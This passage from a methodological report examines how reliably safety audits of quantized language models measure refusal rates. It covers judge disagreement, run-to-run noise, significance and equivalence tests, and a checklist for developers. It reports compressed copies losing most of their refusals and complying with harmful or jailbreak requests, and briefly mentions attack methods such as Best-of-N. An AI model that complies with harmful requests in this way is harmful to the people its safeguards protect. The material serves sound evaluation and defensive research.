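Kadadekar's two judges agreed on 89.9% of labels overall and 91.1% on AdvBench, but only 73.8% on TruthfulQA. The second judge was stricter about harmful content that came with disclaimers. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two judges labeled the same 35,005 replies and agreed on 89.1%. One judge counted 5.6% of the replies as full compliance, and the other counted 8.3%. An evaluator who compared a newly compressed model with a published score from a different judge could mistake such a gap for an effect of compression.

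Two judges can also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies to jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four published judges did only slightly better than chance. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

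Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that judges find easy, so these accuracy figures do not apply to a whole audit. They matter most for jailbreak tests, where doubtful replies can determine the result. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

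### Variation between runs

Even with a perfect judge, a test may give different results on different runs. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). The judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. The figure was 5% to 12% at a temperature of zero and 13% to 24% at a temperature of one.

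Counting partial answers as refusals cut the average instability from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of it depended on the distinction between the two. The instability was also concentrated in borderline requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's definition, while none of the requests about self-harm were.

Whether a model repeats itself exactly at a temperature of zero, as it should, depends on the software. Kaya's models did, but Larsen, using vLLM, got five identical replies for 73.4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and only 17.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B. The judge was also inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B gave five identical replies to 154 requests, and for 9 of these the judge gave the replies different labels.

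Judge noise can greatly affect measured attack success rates. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran four jailbreak attacks and asked the judge for up to ten verdicts on each result. When they counted an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were harmful, one attack's success rate was 86% at a judge temperature of zero and 32% at a temperature of one. At a temperature in between, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points.

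Monteuuis and colleagues go too far in concluding that single verdicts inflate success rates, because their comparison uses a very strict rule that the judge must call a reply harmful ten times out of ten. A reply that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. A majority vote would be a fairer comparison. It still makes sense to run the judge at a temperature of zero and report that setting. A temperature of zero removes the judge's randomness, though not its systematic errors.

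Random flips affect an overall refusal rate less than they affect single requests. Suppose 10% of outcomes differ between two runs of the same model, equally often in each direction. On 220 requests, the two refusal rates would differ by more than about 4 points only 5% of the time. If 20% of outcomes differed, that threshold would be about 6 points. Variation between runs can therefore explain a drop of 3 or 4 points, but not a 20-point drop.

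Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou repeated part of their AdvBench test of quantized KV caches at a temperature of 0.6 with three seeds. In each of four models, the share of original refusals lost differed from the deterministic result by at most 4.66 percentage points. The near-total losses in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were therefore not caused by deterministic decoding. Mistral-7B's loss of about 15% is less clearly due to quantization, because two random runs of the unmodified model might also differ that much, as they did for two of Kaya's models.

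Temperature can also change the rate itself, and the effect differs between models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made models based on Llama more harmful on average, but had no clear effect on models based on Mistral. *Q-resafe* gives an example of the opposite effect, in which lowering Llama-2's temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a refusal into a harmful answer.

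### Testing a difference

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 220 harmful requests to an original model and its compressed copy. The original alone refuses 30 of the requests, and the copy alone refuses 8. The copy's refusal rate is therefore 10 percentage points lower (22/220).

The exact McNemar test shows whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 182 requests on which the models agree. If compression had no net effect, each of the 38 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of 8 or fewer heads in 38 tosses:

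p = 2 · [C(38,0) + C(38,1) + … + C(38,8)] / 2³⁸ ≈ 0.0005

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop. The size of the drop is less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 5 to 15 points. The p-value for a 10-point drop also depends on how many flips produced it.

| Flips to compliance | Flips to refusal | Drop in refusal rate | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 10 points | Below 0.000001 |
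| 30 | 8 | 10 points | 0.0005 |
| 60 | 38 | 10 points | 0.03 |
| 80 | 58 | 10 points | 0.07 |

The smallest loss among Kadadekar's ten dangerous copies was 11.36 points, which would be 25 refusals out of 220. That loss would remain statistically significant unless about 150 of the 220 replies flipped, so chance is an unlikely explanation even for that copy. But the significance test cannot detect a biased keyword count or an effect of different software.

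A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures. If a compressed copy refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, the evaluator needs 299 requests without a failure, and the result still applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

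### No significant change is not the same as no change

Suppose the evaluator uses 100 requests, and the compressed model switches from refusal to compliance on 10 and from compliance to refusal on 5. The McNemar p-value is 0.30, so the 5-point drop in the refusal rate is not significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 11, so the test was too small to show whether safety was preserved.

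Equivalence testing addresses this by presuming that the models differ until the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses the largest acceptable change, then declares the models equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the change lies within that margin. Kaya used a margin of 5 points in either direction. In the forced-start test, the judge's labels gave an interval from −3.0 to +3.0 for Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit copy, which is within the margin. The human labels gave almost the same estimate of the change, +0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to show equivalence.

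Equivalence tests need more prompts than most audits use. If 15% of outcomes flip and the true net change is zero, an evaluator needs about 500 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the two models score within 5 points of each other, and about 1,400 for a margin of 3 points. Kadadekar ran no formal equivalence tests, so although the copies that passed that audit showed no large loss, the audit did not establish that their safety was preserved.

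### Which findings survive

| Finding | Main doubt | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bit KV caches removed about 90% of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B | Garbled replies | The loss of refusals, though not that coherent harmful answers replaced them |
| Some AWQ and GPTQ copies lost more than 50 points | Keyword counts and different software | Losses above 50 points by the judge's labels too, but not rounding as their cause |
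| The 3-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.64 points | Keyword counts | At most 8.18 points by the judge's labels, below the threshold for a hidden failure |
| 4-bit rounding shifted Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in opposite directions | Judge errors and truncation | Both directions, but not the exact size of Qwen's shift |
| FastKV raised jailbreak success | Keyword counts | Unclear until a judge relabels the replies |
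| INT4 rounding made Qwen3-1.7B fulfil more harmful requests | Incoherent replies | Little, since incoherent replies could account for nearly all of the rise |
| Some quantized copies showed no significant change | Too few prompts | Equivalence only where the confidence interval is narrow enough |

The third row also raises a question about Kadadekar's cross-check, in which none of the ten dangerous copies changed category under a second judge. The copy in that row was counted among the ten, but by the first judge's labels it should not have been.

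### A cheaper substitute: the wording of refusals

Kadadekar designed the refusal-wording index to decide which copies need a full safety test. It compares four features of each copy's refusals with the original's: the share with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length. The index rescales each change to between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk.

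The index caught all ten dangerous copies, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate extends down to 72%. Kadadekar recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out one copy each time, and got the same result. This was not a test on new data, because the features and the cut-off stayed the same. The best single feature, the share of distinct openings, caught nine of the ten.

All ten dangerous copies were in AWQ, GPTQ, or the 2-bit and 3-bit GGUF formats. A much simpler rule, flagging every copy in those formats, would catch all ten and clear 22 of the 45 modified copies, one fewer than the index, without generating any replies. Like the index, this rule was chosen after seeing which copies were dangerous, and it would probably fail elsewhere. Since such a simple rule also catches all ten, the index's perfect detection on the data used to calibrate it is weak evidence that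 it would work on other data.

The index may also partly reflect how refusals are counted. If a copy starts to refuse in new words, a keyword count finds fewer refusals, and the wording features change at the same time. The count and the features would then be correlated even if the copy refused as often as before.

Direct testing also takes little compute or money. Generating the safety replies for all 51 combinations in the audit took Kadadekar about 35 hours of GPU time, or less than an hour per combination. The second judge's 11,470 labels cost about $25.

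### An adequate check

Kaya writes that third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command, and that people usually check only their capability. Kaya did not survey releases, so it is still unclear how often developers publish safety results for the quantized versions they release or serve. Outsiders have little data for checking reported refusal rates. Kadadekar looked for public collections of raw refusals from compressed versions of the same model answering the same prompts, and found none.

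The errors described above suggest what a developer's check should include:

1. Test the exact files, software, chat format, cache settings and sampling settings that users will get. In Kaya's tests, the MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B often failed to end its turn. In 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, it went on to write an invented message from the user. No other copy that Kaya tested for this did so.
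2. Run the 16-bit original in the same software, on the same prompts, and count the flips in each direction.
3. Measure a null, which is the change that appears when nothing important has changed. With random sampling, a second run of the original provides one. If the software is fully deterministic, an 8-bit copy can serve instead, as in Kaya's study.
4. Include plain harmful requests, borderline ones and jailbreaks, along with harmless requests of each style. XSTest alone would have missed the extra refusals in Kaya's 4-bit Llama.
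5. If the cache is compressed, add prompts long enough for the compression to take effect. Put rules at the start of the system prompt and vary the position of the harmful request, because many eviction methods favour the end of the prompt.
6. Let replies finish, and use one judge at a temperature of zero for both models, with a separate label for incoherent text. People should then label the pairs on which the judge found a difference, plus a random sample of the rest. That sample must be larger than Kaya's, which left a wide interval.
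7. Choose the acceptable margin before seeing the results, and report the flips and the confidence interval.

One reply per request may not be enough when replies are sampled randomly. At a temperature of one, a single reply from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority label of five runs 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 94.8% of the time. An evaluator can average several replies to each request but should still treat the request as the unit of analysis, because ten replies to one request provide little information about other requests.

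A check that includes many tests will also produce false alarms. If an evaluator runs ten independent tests at the 5% level on a copy that has not changed, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. In Kaya's study, an 8-bit GGUF copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 2.8 percentage points less often than the original (p = 0.027). Correcting for four such comparisons raised the p-value to 0.11.

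If the 90% interval lies inside the margin for every kind of prompt, the copy passes for the prompts and settings tested. If the interval for any kind of prompt lies entirely outside the margin, the copy has changed too much. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the evaluator needs to test more prompts before approving the copy.
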